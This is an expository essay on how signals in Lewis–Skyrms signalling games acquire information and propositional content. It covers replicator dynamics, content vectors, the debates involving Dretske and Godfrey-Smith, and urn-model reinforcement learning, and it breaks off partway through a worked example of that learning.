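# How signals acquire propositional content through learning: Skyrms's claim that information can be created

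## How can an arbitrary signal come to mean anything?

A signalling game is a mathematical model of communication in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. The American philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signs can have meaning by convention alone. Brian Skyrms, also an American philosopher, later used it to argue that signals with no initial meaning can come to carry information, and eventually the kind of content a sentence has, through natural selection or trial-and-error learning. On his account, neither party needs to intend anything by the signal or understand it.

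Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, illustrate the game with an episode from the American Revolution. Robert Newton, the sexton of Boston's North Church, watched for the British army. He was to hang one lantern in the steeple if the soldiers came by land and two if they came by sea. Paul Revere watched the steeple from the opposite shore, ready to ride out with the matching warning. A single lantern has no natural connection to a march by land, and the opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it.

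Revere and the sexton could use English to agree on their code. But English is also a set of conventions, and the first people to use language had no earlier language in which to agree on theirs.

### Quine's circle and Lewis's way out

W. V. Quine, who supervised Lewis's doctorate, had raised this difficulty in 1936 against the logical positivists, who held that the truths of logic are true by conventions of meaning. As Huttegger (2007) reconstructs the objection in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, conventions come about by agreement, and people need at least a rudimentary language to reach agreement. That language has its own conventions, which the account leaves unexplained, so any explanation of meaning by convention is circular. Rousseau had made a similar argument in 1755.

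Lewis denied the first step, that a convention needs an agreement. Following David Hume, he held that people who repeatedly face the same problem can settle into a regular way of handling it, which each has reason to keep up as long as the others do. VanDrunen and Herrmann give his conditions in *Naturalizing Natural Salience*. The problem must have more than one solution, the people involved must want above all that everyone adopts the same one, and they must all stick to it for that reason. Driving on the left meets these conditions. Lewis proposed that the use of words does too, and he used the signalling game to show it.

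### The two-state game

In the simplest version, a fair coin toss decides whether the world is in state 1 or state 2. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees the signal and does act 1 or act 2. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act's number matches the state's, and 0 otherwise. They therefore have common interest, meaning that they prefer the same acts in every state, and the sender gains nothing by misleading the receiver.

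A strategy is a rule for what a player does in each possible situation. The sender has four strategies, two that use a different signal for each state and two that ignore the state. The receiver also has four, two that respond to the signal and two that ignore it. The table, which follows Huttegger's analysis, gives each player's average payoff for every pairing of a sender strategy with a receiver strategy.

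| Sender's strategy | Receiver: act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Receiver: act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two pairings with a payoff of 1 are what Lewis called signalling systems, in which the act always matches the state. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They are also strict, because a player who does so gets a lower payoff. Huttegger shows that in every game of this type with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, the signalling systems are the only strict equilibria in which each player follows one fixed strategy. If a convention is a strict equilibrium with at least one alternative, then signalling systems are the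 only candidates for a convention in these games.

In other equilibria, though, nobody communicates. Suppose the sender always sends A and the receiver always does act 1. The receiver cannot improve by attending to the signal, because it is the same in both states, and the sender cannot improve by using B as well, because the receiver ignores the signal. Sending the same signal in both states is called pooling, and here the players succeed half the time by luck. All four pairings in which both players ignore what they see are equilibria of this kind. A player who deviates alone from one of them gains nothing but also loses nothing, so they are weaker equilibria than signalling systems.

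Where the table shows a zero, the sender uses a distinct signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with a distinct act, always the wrong one. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, points out that these signals are as informative as signals can be, both about the state and about what the receiver will do, yet it seems natural to say that communication has failed. Skyrms thinks we can explain this failure in terms of the game, without asking what the sender meant. Because the players have common interest, he counts perfect information as perfectly transmitted when the receiver acts just as he would if he could see the state.

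The signals are arbitrary in the precise sense that swapping A and B throughout both players' strategies leaves every payoff unchanged. This symmetry also makes it hard to explain how the players settle on a meaning, because nothing in the game favours one signalling system over the other.

### What Lewis's answer leaves out

A full account of a convention has to explain why people keep to it and how they arrived at it. Lewis explained the first by common knowledge. Each player knows the payoffs and knows that the other is rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on, so neither has reason to doubt that the other will stick to the code. He explained the second by salience, which means that one solution stands out and everybody can see that it does. Huttegger repeats Lewis's example of a traveller who finds a patch of quicksand and could warn whoever comes next by leaving a scarecrow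 sunk in it up to the chest.

In his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms objected to both answers. The appeal to common knowledge doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from, and it is circular if players could acquire it only by already understanding one another. The appeal to salience fails when a game's two codes are mirror images, because neither stands out. Nature sometimes supplies a salient solution, but an explanation that depends on it covers only the easy cases. Huttegger adds that salience may already presuppose meaning. The scarecrow works as a warning only if the traveller already takes it to stand for a person, and perhaps for himself.

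Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden defended Lewis in 2003, arguing that his common knowledge is less extravagant than the endless regress suggests, because he derives it from background information and habits of inference that the players have reason to believe they share. Huttegger replies that this belief also needs explaining. The reply seems right about how meaning originates, because the players in Cubitt and Sugden's reconstruction still start with a good deal of mutual understanding, though less than the regress would require.

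Even if we grant Lewis's assumption of common knowledge, his model has a deeper limitation. His players have beliefs and preferences, and beliefs are already about things. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, gives this as part of the reason the model had little influence on philosophers who wanted to explain meaning in natural terms. Lewis answered Quine about agreement by showing how meaning could pass from thoughts to signals among creatures whose thoughts already had meaning, but this cannot fully explain where meaning comes from.

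### From rational choice to selection and learning

Skyrms kept the game and replaced the players. In the 1996 book he imagined a population whose members simply have strategies, as animals have instincts, and who leave more offspring the better they do. The standard equation for this process, the replicator dynamics, is

dp/dt = p (u − ū),

where p is the share of the population that uses a given strategy, u is the average payoff to that strategy and ū is the average payoff in the population as a whole. Strategies that do better than average spread, and the others shrink.

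A small example shows how this can replace the reasoning in Lewis's account. Suppose a population of senders is split evenly between the two codes, and in a separate population of receivers 60 per cent answer A with act 1 and B with act 2, while 40 per cent do the reverse. A sender who uses A for state 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of encounters, and a sender with the opposite code in 40 per cent, so the first kind becomes more common. This raises the payoff of receivers who answer A with act 1, and the two populations push each other towards a single signalling system. No individual has compared the options or formed a belief about anyone else. A large part of Skyrms's case is his account of this symmetry breaking, in which a process that favours neither code ends in one of them.

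Selection also replaces common knowledge in keeping signalling systems stable. Huttegger cites a proof by Wärneryd (1993) that signalling systems are the only evolutionarily stable strategies in these games. Once nearly everybody uses one, selection eliminates any small group that deviates. Calcott and colleagues note that because the model no longer requires rationality, it applies to monkey calls, the chemicals that bacteria exude, and even signals between the parts of a single organism.

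Learning is the parallel case, in which individuals change over repeated play. The same sender and receiver keep interacting, and each becomes more likely to do again whatever has succeeded. Skyrms models this by drawing balls from urns and, after each success, adding a ball of the colour just drawn. Lewis had already told an informal story in which players coordinate by luck, remember it, and so tend to act the same way next time. VanDrunen and Herrmann credit Skyrms with making that story quantitative and showing how little rationality the players need.

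### The thesis

Selection reliably produces a signalling system when there are two equally likely states. When the two states are not equally likely, or when there are three states, it sometimes settles on full or partial pooling. Skyrms overstated the result in 1996, when he wrote that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty", using an old term for a probability so close to 1 that nobody could perceive the difference. He quotes that line and writes "I was wrong" in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of *Signals* (2010).

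The more careful thesis that survives is on page 39 of the same book: "Evolution can create information". Skyrms extends the claim to learning in the abstract of *The flow of information in signaling games*, a paper from the same year, where he writes that signals which carry no information at first may spontaneously acquire informational content "by evolutionary or learning dynamics". In the draft of *Signals*, he asks whether unsophisticated learning can generate meaningful signalling "under favorable conditions", and answers yes. Because these claims are about what can happen, examples of failure do not refute them, though they do bear on how much actual communication the model could explain.

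The thesis reflects a disagreement with the British philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 separated two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles because they go together with measles, which Grice called natural meaning. A doctor who says "You have measles" means it in another way, because she intends to affect her patient through the patient's recognition of that intention. Skyrms replies that "all meaning is natural meaning". He thinks Grice found a real distinction but misdescribed it. In his view, the distinction is between conventional and non-conventional meaning, and conventional meaning is also natural because evolution and learning are natural processes that create conventions.

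On Grice's approach, an account of signals has to begin with minds. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, observes that Skyrms's models permit the opposite order, in which signals come first and philosophers might eventually explain mental representation as signalling inside the head. Skyrms allows that a sender's state may be an intention and a receiver's act a conclusion about it, but he denies that the model needs either.

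"Evolution can create information" and its counterpart for learning combine claims that could be true separately. The most modest is that signals come to carry information. The conditional probability of a state given a signal is the fraction of the signal's uses that occur in that state. While the sender in the two-state game is still choosing at random, half of all A signals are sent in state 1, so an observer who sees A learns nothing about the state. In a signalling system that uses A for state 1, all A signals are sent in state 1, so the signal raises the probability of that state from ½ to 1. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it moves such probabilities.

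The word "create" also implies that this information is new, but a sceptic may object that the sender could see the state all along. Selection or learning has connected a previously unconnected state and signal, and one can ask whether that makes information or transfers information that already existed. Skyrms's own remarks support both readings. Five pages after the thesis, in a passage that Calcott and colleagues quote, he says that the world is full of information and that what sets biology apart is the role of adaptive processes in transferring it.

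The most contested step is the one to propositional content, which rules some states out and leaves others open, as "state 1 or state 2" does in a game with three states. A signal that raises the probability of state 1 from ½ to 0.9 carries information without ruling out any state. For Skyrms, propositional content is the special case in which a signal lowers the probability of some states to zero. Birch estimates that many philosophers, and some students of animal behaviour, would resist this. They accept that a vervet monkey's eagle call tends to go with eagles, but not that the call represents the proposition that an eagle is near, since a proposition can be false and it is hard to see how a mere correlation could be. Huttegger raises a different doubt, about whether an alarm call means that a predator is present or that the hearer should take cover. Skyrms later softened his view of how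 information and content are related. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019) treats the transfer of information as the starting point and says that propositional content "crystallizes out" once signalling has settled into a practice, after which a signal's content and the information it carries may differ.

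## How much information does a signal carry, and when is its content a proposition?

Skyrms bases both his measure of information and his account of content on how a signal changes the probability of a state. We can calculate from these changes which signals have propositional content.

### From a ratio to a number of bits

For any state and any signal, he expresses this change as a ratio:

P(state | signal) / P(state)

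The vertical bar means "given". The ratio is above 1 if the signal makes the state more probable, below 1 if less probable, and 1 if the signal makes no difference. Suppose the British were equally likely to come by land or by sea. A single lantern in the steeple raises the probability that they are coming by land from 0.5 to 1, so the ratio is 2.

Skyrms then takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which is the power to which one must raise 2 to get the ratio. The logarithm of 2 is 1, that of 4 is 2, that of 1 is 0 and that of ½ is −1. The result, measured in bits, is positive if the signal favours the state and negative if the signal counts against it. Calcott and colleagues calculate that the single lantern carries 1 bit in favour of a march by land.

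Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, explains why a logarithm is the right function. A certain event should carry no information, less probable events should carry more, and the information in two unrelated events should add up. The negative logarithm of the probability meets these conditions, and any other function that meets them differs only in the choice of unit. One toss of a fair coin gives 1 bit. Any particular pair of results from two tosses has probability ½ × ½ and gives 2 bits. Likewise, learning which of four equally likely states has occurred gives 2 bits. If a signal first narrows the possibilities to two equally likely states, learning which one has occurred gives only 1 bit, so the signal has supplied 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The logarithm of Skyrms's ratio is always a difference of this kind.

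A signal usually bears on several states at once. To get the total quantity of information in it, Skyrms averages over the states, giving each a weight equal to its probability given the signal:

Σ P(state | signal) × log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

Here Σ means the sum over all states. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, introduced in 1951. It is zero when the signal changes no probabilities and positive otherwise, even though some terms may be negative.

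The mutual information between signals and states is the average of the information in each signal, weighted by how often the sender uses that signal. It can differ a good deal from the information in a particular signal. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes a partial pooling equilibrium in a game with three states, where the sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for both state 2 and state 3. If the states are equally likely, the signal for state 1 carries 1.58 bits and the ambiguous signal only 0.58. The ambiguous signal is twice as common, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. In a signalling system for the same game, every signal would carry 1.58 bits.

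The gap is much wider when a state is rare. If an eagle is near on one occasion in a thousand, and a monkey gives its eagle call on exactly those occasions, the call carries about 10 bits. Silence carries almost nothing, because the absence of an eagle was nearly certain anyway, and the mutual information is only about 0.01 bits. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, reports that the philosopher Fred Dretske passed over mutual information because he wanted to know what an individual signal carries, which an average over all signals cannot show.

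### Whose probabilities are these?

Godfrey-Smith points out that, for Skyrms, a signal "changes" a probability only in the sense that the probability given the signal differs from the probability without it. Nobody has to notice the difference. The probabilities are objective, and Skyrms identifies them with frequencies in the population, not with anyone's beliefs. Birch finds this reasonable for the infinite populations of most of Skyrms's models but more dubious for finite ones, where a few chance events can change a frequency.

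In a model, the probability of a state given a signal depends only on how often each state occurs and how often the sender uses the signal in each state. Suppose there are four equally likely states and the sender has two signals, A and B. In states 1 and 2, the sender uses A nine times out of ten. In states 3 and 4, the sender uses A by mistake one time in ten. If each state occurs 100 times, the sender uses A 90 + 90 + 10 + 10 = 200 times, and 90 of those are in state 1. The probability of state 1 given A is therefore 90/200, or 0.45.

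The information in A changes if the sender's habits change, even though A is still the same sound or lantern. It also changes if those habits stay fixed but the states become more or less common. Skyrms can therefore follow information as the players learn, using their current strategies at any stage to calculate what each signal carries.

The same formulas apply to acts, with P(act | signal) and P(act) in place of the probabilities of states. Skyrms describes information about states as a measure of how well the sender discriminates between them, and information about acts as a measure of how effectively the signal changes what the receiver is likely to do. The two measures need not rise together. If the sender has a perfect code but the receiver always does act 1, the signals carry full information about the states and none about the acts. The measure for acts does not by itself establish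 that the signal causes the act, a difficulty that Calcott and colleagues emphasize.

These formulas do not include payoffs. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, notes that Skyrms uses only the probabilities of the states, the sender's strategy and the receiver's strategy. A signal that distinguishes a leopard from an eagle therefore carries no more information than one that distinguishes two equally common kinds of harmless bird. Martínez objects that such a measure can be calculated only after the players have adopted strategies, so it cannot help explain why they adopted them.

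He recommends another branch of information theory, which calculates the least information that must pass from states to acts for the players to reach a given level of success. In a game with three equally likely states, players can succeed a third of the time without transmitting any information, but they need 1.58 bits to succeed every time. One can calculate this minimum from the payoffs and the probabilities of the states before anyone has a strategy. His complaint is fair, but Skyrms's measure still shows how much information the signals carry at each stage. We have to look at the learning process to explain how they came to carry it.

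### The content vector and the special case of a proposition

We cannot tell what a signal is about from the quantity of information it carries. In the four-state game, suppose the sender makes no mistakes, using A only in states 1 and 2 and B only in states 3 and 4. Each signal carries exactly 1 bit, but they differ in content.

To capture the difference, Skyrms keeps the separate logarithms instead of averaging them. The informational content of a signal is the whole list, or vector, with one entry per state:

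⟨log₂ [P(state 1 | signal) / P(state 1)], log₂ [P(state 2 | signal) / P(state 2)], …⟩

Signal A raises the probabilities of states 1 and 2 from 0.25 to 0.5, a ratio of 2, so their entries are log₂ 2 = 1. It lowers the probabilities of states 3 and 4 to zero. Zero has no logarithm, but logarithms fall without limit as numbers approach zero, and Skyrms writes −∞ for these entries. Birch considers this harmless. The vector for A is ⟨1, 1, −∞, −∞⟩ and the vector for B is ⟨−∞, −∞, 1, 1⟩. States 3 and 4 have zero probability given A, so they have no weight in the average, and the quantity of information in A is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit.

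An entry of −∞ means that the sender never uses the signal in that state. Skyrms takes a signal's propositional content to be the remaining states joined by "or". For A this is "state 1 or state 2". Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and here the states serve as the worlds. So the proposition can never be false when the sender uses the signal, which is the main objection to the account.

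For the sender who makes a mistake one time in ten, the four states have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 given A. The vector is ⟨0.85, 0.85, −2.32, −2.32⟩, and the quantity of information is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. The signal would still help someone bet on the state, but it rules no state out. The only proposition the vector could give is "state 1, 2, 3 or 4", which is always true. On Skyrms's definition, the signal therefore has informational content but no propositional content.

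The table sets these cases beside some others, all with four equally likely states. The third row is an example of Birch's.

| Probabilities of states 1 to 4, given the signal | Informational content | Quantity in bits | Propositional content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | ⟨0, 0, 0, 0⟩ | 0 | None |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | ⟨1, 1, −∞, −∞⟩ | 1 | State 1 or state 2 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩ | 1.03 | State 1 or state 2 |
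| 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | ⟨0.85, 0.85, −2.32, −2.32⟩ | 0.53 | None |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | ⟨0.42, 0.42, 0.42, −∞⟩ | 0.42 | State 1, state 2 or state 3 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | ⟨1.96, −4.64, −4.64, −4.64⟩ | 1.76 | None |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | ⟨2, −∞, −∞, −∞⟩ | 2 | State 1 |

This is why Skyrms calls propositions a special case. Any propositional content a signal has can be read off its vector, but most possible vectors contain no −∞ and so yield no proposition. Even when a vector does yield a proposition, it contains more information than the proposition. For example, Birch's signal rules out the same states as the signal above it in the table, but it also favours state 1 over state 2, which the proposition "state 1 or state 2" leaves out.

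The table also shows that a signal has propositional content only if it rules out a state completely. A signal that merely excludes state 4 has some, although it carries only 0.42 bits, while one that makes state 1 almost certain carries 1.76 bits and has none. This matters for learning because nobody permanently removes a ball in Skyrms's urn model, so if every urn starts with a ball of each colour, the sender always has some chance of drawing the wrong signal. After any finite number of plays, the signals may carry nearly all the available information and still rule nothing out, so by the strict definition they gain propositional content only in the limit. Skyrms and Barrett allow for this in their later paper by requiring only that usage be approximately at a separating equilibrium.

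Skyrms's 2008 paper on multiple senders gives a more natural setting than the four-state game, which may look contrived because a sender who can see the state would do better with four signals. One sender can see only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Another can see only whether it is odd or even. Each has two signals, and the receiver, who gets a signal from both, has four acts, one for each state. If the states are equally likely and everyone has learned a signalling system, each signal carries 1 bit. Together, "state 1 or state 2" and "state 1 or state 3" leave only state 1, so the pair carries 2 bits. If the second signal had just repeated the first, it would still have carried 1 bit on its own but added nothing. The receiver's success depends on which states the signals exclude, which the number of bits in each signal does not show.

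### Dretske and the demand for certainty

Skyrms treats information as the general notion and propositions as the special case, an ordering that makes most sense as a response to Dretske. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

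In a signalling game, a signal carries the information "state 1 or state 2" in Dretske's sense when the probabilities of those two states, given the signal, add up to 1. Every other state then has an entry of −∞ in the signal's content vector. Leaving background knowledge aside, this is Skyrms's condition for propositional content. Dretske's theory of information in general is therefore, for Skyrms, a theory of one extreme kind of information.

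The usual complaint about Dretske's definition is that hardly any real signal meets it. A ringing doorbell is a good sign of a visitor, but as Scarantino observes, children sometimes ring and run away, so the probability of a visitor is below 1. On Dretske's definition, the bell therefore carries no information that anybody is there. Dretske also required a law of nature to guarantee the connection. He later asked only for some condition that explains why the correlation persists, but he still required the correlation to be perfect.

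A group of later theories drops that requirement, and Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, compares several of them. Their subject is natural information, the kind that smoke carries about fire. They differ over what should replace certainty:

- Ruth Millikan asks for a correlation that holds for a reason, at least within some region, and that has been strong enough to influence how organisms use the sign.
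- Nicholas Shea requires that the state be more probable when the sign occurs than when it doesn't, again for an underlying reason.
- Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini also require the sign to raise the probability, but they accept accidental correlations.
- Skyrms goes furthest, by Stegmann's reckoning, because he counts any change in probability, up or down.

The dispute over accidental correlations has little bearing on signalling games, where the sender's strategy explains any correlation between signals and states. But Stegmann also distinguishes how often one event accompanies another from whether it makes the other more probable, and that distinction does matter there. If shocks follow 20 per cent of tones and are just as common without a tone, the tone carries zero bits about the shock on Skyrms's measure.

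Animals seem to be sensitive to the same difference. Stegmann describes experiments in which Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When shocks followed 40 per cent of tones and never came without one, the rats learned to associate the two as strongly as they could. When shocks followed 20 per cent of tones, and again never came without one, the association was almost as strong. But when the probability of a shock was 20 per cent with or without the tone, the rats hardly learned to connect them. So imperfect correlations can support learning, which one would not expect if only Dretske's kind of information were useful. Learning seems to depend on whether the tone changes the probability of a shock.

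Stegmann reports another result that is harder to fit to Skyrms's measure. If rats have learned to expect a shock after a noise, and experimenters then present a light together with the noise, the rats do not learn to expect a shock from the light alone. The light by itself raises the probability of a shock, but it adds nothing for a rat that has just heard the noise.

Scarantino's theory allows for this, because he makes information relative to background data. If you already know that John must be at the gym, the office or the bar, learning that he is at neither the gym nor the office tells you that he is at the bar. Without that background, he could still be in many places. For given background data, the information is still objective. Skyrms's formula uses only the overall frequency of the states as background. This is harmless in the simplest games, where the receiver has no other source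 of information, but it would overstate how much a receiver learns from a signal if the receiver could also glimpse the state.

### Changes in probability or the resulting probabilities?

Godfrey-Smith accepts that content need not be propositional, but he thinks Skyrms's vector contains the wrong numbers, because a receiver has to act on how the world probably is. Learning how far the signal has moved the probabilities adds nothing if the receiver can already get the new probabilities from the signal, and can't guide its action otherwise.

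A small game supports his point. Suppose state 1 occurs nine times out of ten and state 2 once. The sender uses signal A every time state 2 occurs and a third of the time state 1 occurs. In forty plays, A accompanies 12 of the 36 cases of state 1 and all 4 cases of state 2. The probability of state 2 given A is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, up from 0.1, and the vector is ⟨−0.26, 1.32⟩. Judging by the vector, A points clearly towards state 2. But one needs the probabilities themselves to see that state 1 is still three times as likely, and that a receiver who gets the same payoff for either correct match should therefore keep doing act 1.

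Godfrey-Smith therefore considers treating a signal's content as the list of probabilities given the signal, which in this game would be ⟨0.75, 0.25⟩. But he notes that a signal that leaves every probability unchanged, and so carries zero bits, would still have such a list as its content. It seems odd for a signal that carries no information to have a definite content.

He has a partial answer. If none of the available signals ever changes the probabilities, we can decline to call them signals. If only some of them leave the probabilities unchanged, the oddity disappears. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain doesn't change the probability of rain, but it is still meaningful, because on another day the forecaster might have said 90 per cent. This seems convincing, though it makes the content of one signal depend on how the sender uses the others.

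In the end Godfrey-Smith doubts that we need to choose. He suspects that the word "content" misleads by suggesting that a meaning is either inside a sign or not, when a signal may be related to the world in many ways that matter for different purposes. He also questions the vector for acts, because he finds it hard to see why a receiver should need to know how the probabilities of its own acts have changed. He would treat that side of a signal as more like an instruction.

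Scarantino traces the disagreement to an ambiguity that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed in 1950. Saying that evidence confirms a hypothesis can mean that the hypothesis is now highly probable, or only that it is more probable than before. Dretske's definition of information required both an increase in probability and a final probability of 1. Scarantino thinks a full description of a signal's content should likewise give both the change in each state's probability and its final value. He also objects that Skyrms's vector doesn't name the states. Two signals about entirely different matters could share the vector ⟨1, 3.4, −1, −1⟩, but they surely don't have the same content. He concedes that Skyrms could fix this by labelling the entries.

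Rescorla's rats help to show why both the change in probability and the resulting probability matter. In two of his conditions, the probability of a shock after the tone was 20 per cent, but the rats learned the association only in the one where the tone raised the probability. The change in probability thus affects whether an animal comes to treat something as a sign at all. Once it does, it needs the resulting probability to decide how to act.

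The choice between the two lists makes no difference for propositional content. Anyone who knows how common the states are can convert either list into the other, and a state that sometimes occurs has an entry of −∞ in Skyrms's vector exactly when its probability given the signal is zero. Godfrey-Smith says that Skyrms's point about propositions survives on the alternative view. The objection therefore applies only to the general notion of content, of which propositional content is meant to be a special case.

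### Is there meaning in Shannon's theory after all?

Skyrms took his mathematics from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon had said that meaning was irrelevant to his engineering problem, and most philosophers since have concluded that his theory measures amounts of information and does not help explain content. Isaac disagrees, and defends Skyrms's vector, which he calls an s-vector, as a theory of meaning that Shannon's mathematics already contained.

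Isaac's case is partly historical. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleagues independently developed much of the same mathematics as Shannon. Shannon wanted to transmit messages reliably whatever they meant, but Turing wanted to find out what intercepted messages meant and how the Germans had set their Enigma machines. He therefore needed to measure how strongly a piece of text supported one hypothesis over another, and he used the logarithm of the same ratio. Isaac argues that averaging these logarithms, as the Kullback-Leibler measure does, erases the particular content of a signal, and that leaving them unaveraged is enough to recover it.

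Isaac holds that a theory of meaning should assign each signal a single object that captures everything the signal conveys and that we can check against the world. The vector does this. It also allows signals to be more or less similar in meaning. For example, dark clouds and low pressure both raise the probability of rain, so their vectors lie close together.

In other ways vectors behave unlike the meanings of sentences. Learning that a die has come up two raises the probability of an even number from 0.5 to 1, but learning that it has not come up two lowers it only to 0.4. The vector for "not two" is therefore not the reverse of the vector for "two", and in general one cannot work out the vector for a combination of events from the vectors for its parts. Isaac thinks it would be chauvinism to demand that every theory of meaning follow the pattern of logic. He may be right about clouds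 and smoke, but this limits the vector as a model of language, where we understand new sentences by combining the meanings of familiar words. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, uses what he calls the standard information-theoretic machinery for signalling games to argue that syntax alone cannot produce this kind of combination.

Isaac cites an experiment against Godfrey-Smith's alternative. John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy counted how often words appear near one another in a large body of text and tried many ways of turning the counts into a representation of each word's meaning. They tested these on tasks such as sorting words into categories and answering synonym questions from an English exam for foreign students. The best representation was a version of Skyrms's vector, with nearby words in place of states. Lists of the resulting probabilities,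 which correspond to Godfrey-Smith's proposal, did worse under every method of comparison they tried.

The result gives Skyrms less support than Isaac suggests. The plain vector did worst of all the representations, and the best was a version that replaced every negative entry with zero. Isaac attributes this to the limited amount of text, in which two words may fail to appear together by chance and so produce a huge negative number. He points out that the corrected version won by a larger margin with even less text. His explanation is reasonable, but propositional content depends on the entries that Bullinaria and Levy discarded, since a signal excludes a state by having an entry of −∞ for it, so their success doesn't support that part of Skyrms's account.

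The tests also measured how similar words are to one another, whereas Godfrey-Smith was asking what a receiver needs in order to act. Changes in probability could easily be the better guide to similarity while the resulting probabilities are better for guiding action. Isaac himself says that words carry this kind of information about other words, and that it differs from their conventional meaning, which concerns the world.

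Isaac's strongest claim is that content of this sort exists wherever there are stable correlations, whether or not any organism uses them. On this view, smoke had a vector before anything could smell it. In Skyrms's games, however, every entry in every signal's vector is zero while the sender is still choosing at random, and a correlation can appear only if the sender's behaviour changes.

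## How does reinforcement learning make random signals informative?

In Skyrms's urn model, the sender's behaviour changes in response to past successes. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov, 2009) proves that two players who learn this way in the two-state game reach a signalling system with probability 1. This theorem is Skyrms's strongest support for the claim that learning can create information.

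### The urn model

The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked A and B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked 1 and 2. At the start every urn holds one ball of each kind, so both players choose completely at random. Each round then has four steps:

1. A fair coin toss decides whether the state is 1 or 2.
2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for that state, sends the signal marked on it and puts the ball back.
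3. The receiver draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal, does the act marked on it and puts the ball back.
4. If the act matches the state, both players win, and each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from. If they lose, they leave the urns as they were.

A player's chance of making a given choice therefore equals that choice's share of the balls in the urn. Each player needs to know only which urn to use, which ball they drew and whether they won. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, point out that the players need not realise they are coordinating, or even that they are in a communication game.

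In the draft of *Signals*, Skyrms begins with an easier version in which each player learns a whole strategy, such as "A in state 1, B in state 2", and strategies that ignore the state or the signal are excluded. He then objects that "the modeler has done some of the work for the learners". When the sender instead has a separate urn for each state and the receiver has one for each signal, the sender can come to ignore the state and the receiver to ignore the signal, so the players may end up pooling.

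More sophisticated players could solve this game easily. Argiento and colleagues mention one simple method, in which the sender picks an arbitrary code and keeps it while the receiver gradually adapts to it. Nodes in a computer network could do this, but someone would have to assign the two roles in advance. In the urn model, both players adapt to each other at the same time.

### Where the rule comes from

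The rule comes from psychology. Around sixty years ago, Richard Herrnstein proposed the matching law, according to which the share of an animal's choices that go to an option equals the share of its rewards that have come from that option. According to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, the law accounts for the overall pattern of choice in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, though most studies find that animals choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts. Skyrms turns the law into a rule for single choices by making the probability of an action proportional to the total reward it has brought so far.

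The economists Roth and Erev had already used the same rule in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995). In their basic model, a player has a number for each strategy, called a propensity, and adds any payoff the strategy earns to that number. They wanted the model to fit two well-established findings, that people and animals tend to repeat what has worked and that they learn quickly at first and then more slowly. The urns reproduce both. Adding one A ball raises the share of A from 0.5 to about 0.667 in an urn of two balls, but only to about 0.5005 in an urn of a thousand.

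Roth and Erev compared simple models of this type with experiments in which people played a bargaining game, a market game and a game about paying for a public good. The models reproduced the main features of the results, including that behaviour in the bargaining game did not approach the standard equilibrium prediction. None of these was a signalling game, so the comparison supports the rule as a rough description of how people learn but does not show whether they would learn to signal this way. Theorists still use the rule. For example, the players in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) learn from urns of the same kind.

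### The first win

Suppose the players' first win comes in state 1, with signal A and act 1. The sender adds an A ball to the urn for state 1, which now holds two A balls and one B ball. The receiver adds a ball marked 1 to the urn for A. The other two urns still hold one ball of each kind.

The sender now uses A with probability 2/3 in state 1 but still with probability 1/2 in state 2. Since the states are equally likely, the overall probability of A is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 7/12, of which 4/12 comes from state 1. The probability of state 1 given A is therefore 4/7, up from 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probability of state 1 given B has fallen to 2/5.

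Both signals now carry information by Skyrms's measure. A's content vector has changed from ⟨0, 0⟩ to ⟨0.19, −0.22⟩, and B's is now ⟨−0.32, 0.26⟩. A carries about 0.015 bits of information and B about 0.029 bits. The mutual information has risen from 0 to about 0.02 bits. The signals also carry about 0.02 bits about the receiver's acts, because the receiver is now more likely to do act 1 after A than after B.

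B carries more information than A even though no B ball has yet contributed to a win. This is because information depends on the contrast between states, and the sender now uses B less often in state 1 than in state 2. The first win also gives the sender a reason to prefer B in state 2. Using A there now wins only a third of the time, because the urn for A favours act 1, while using B still wins half the time.

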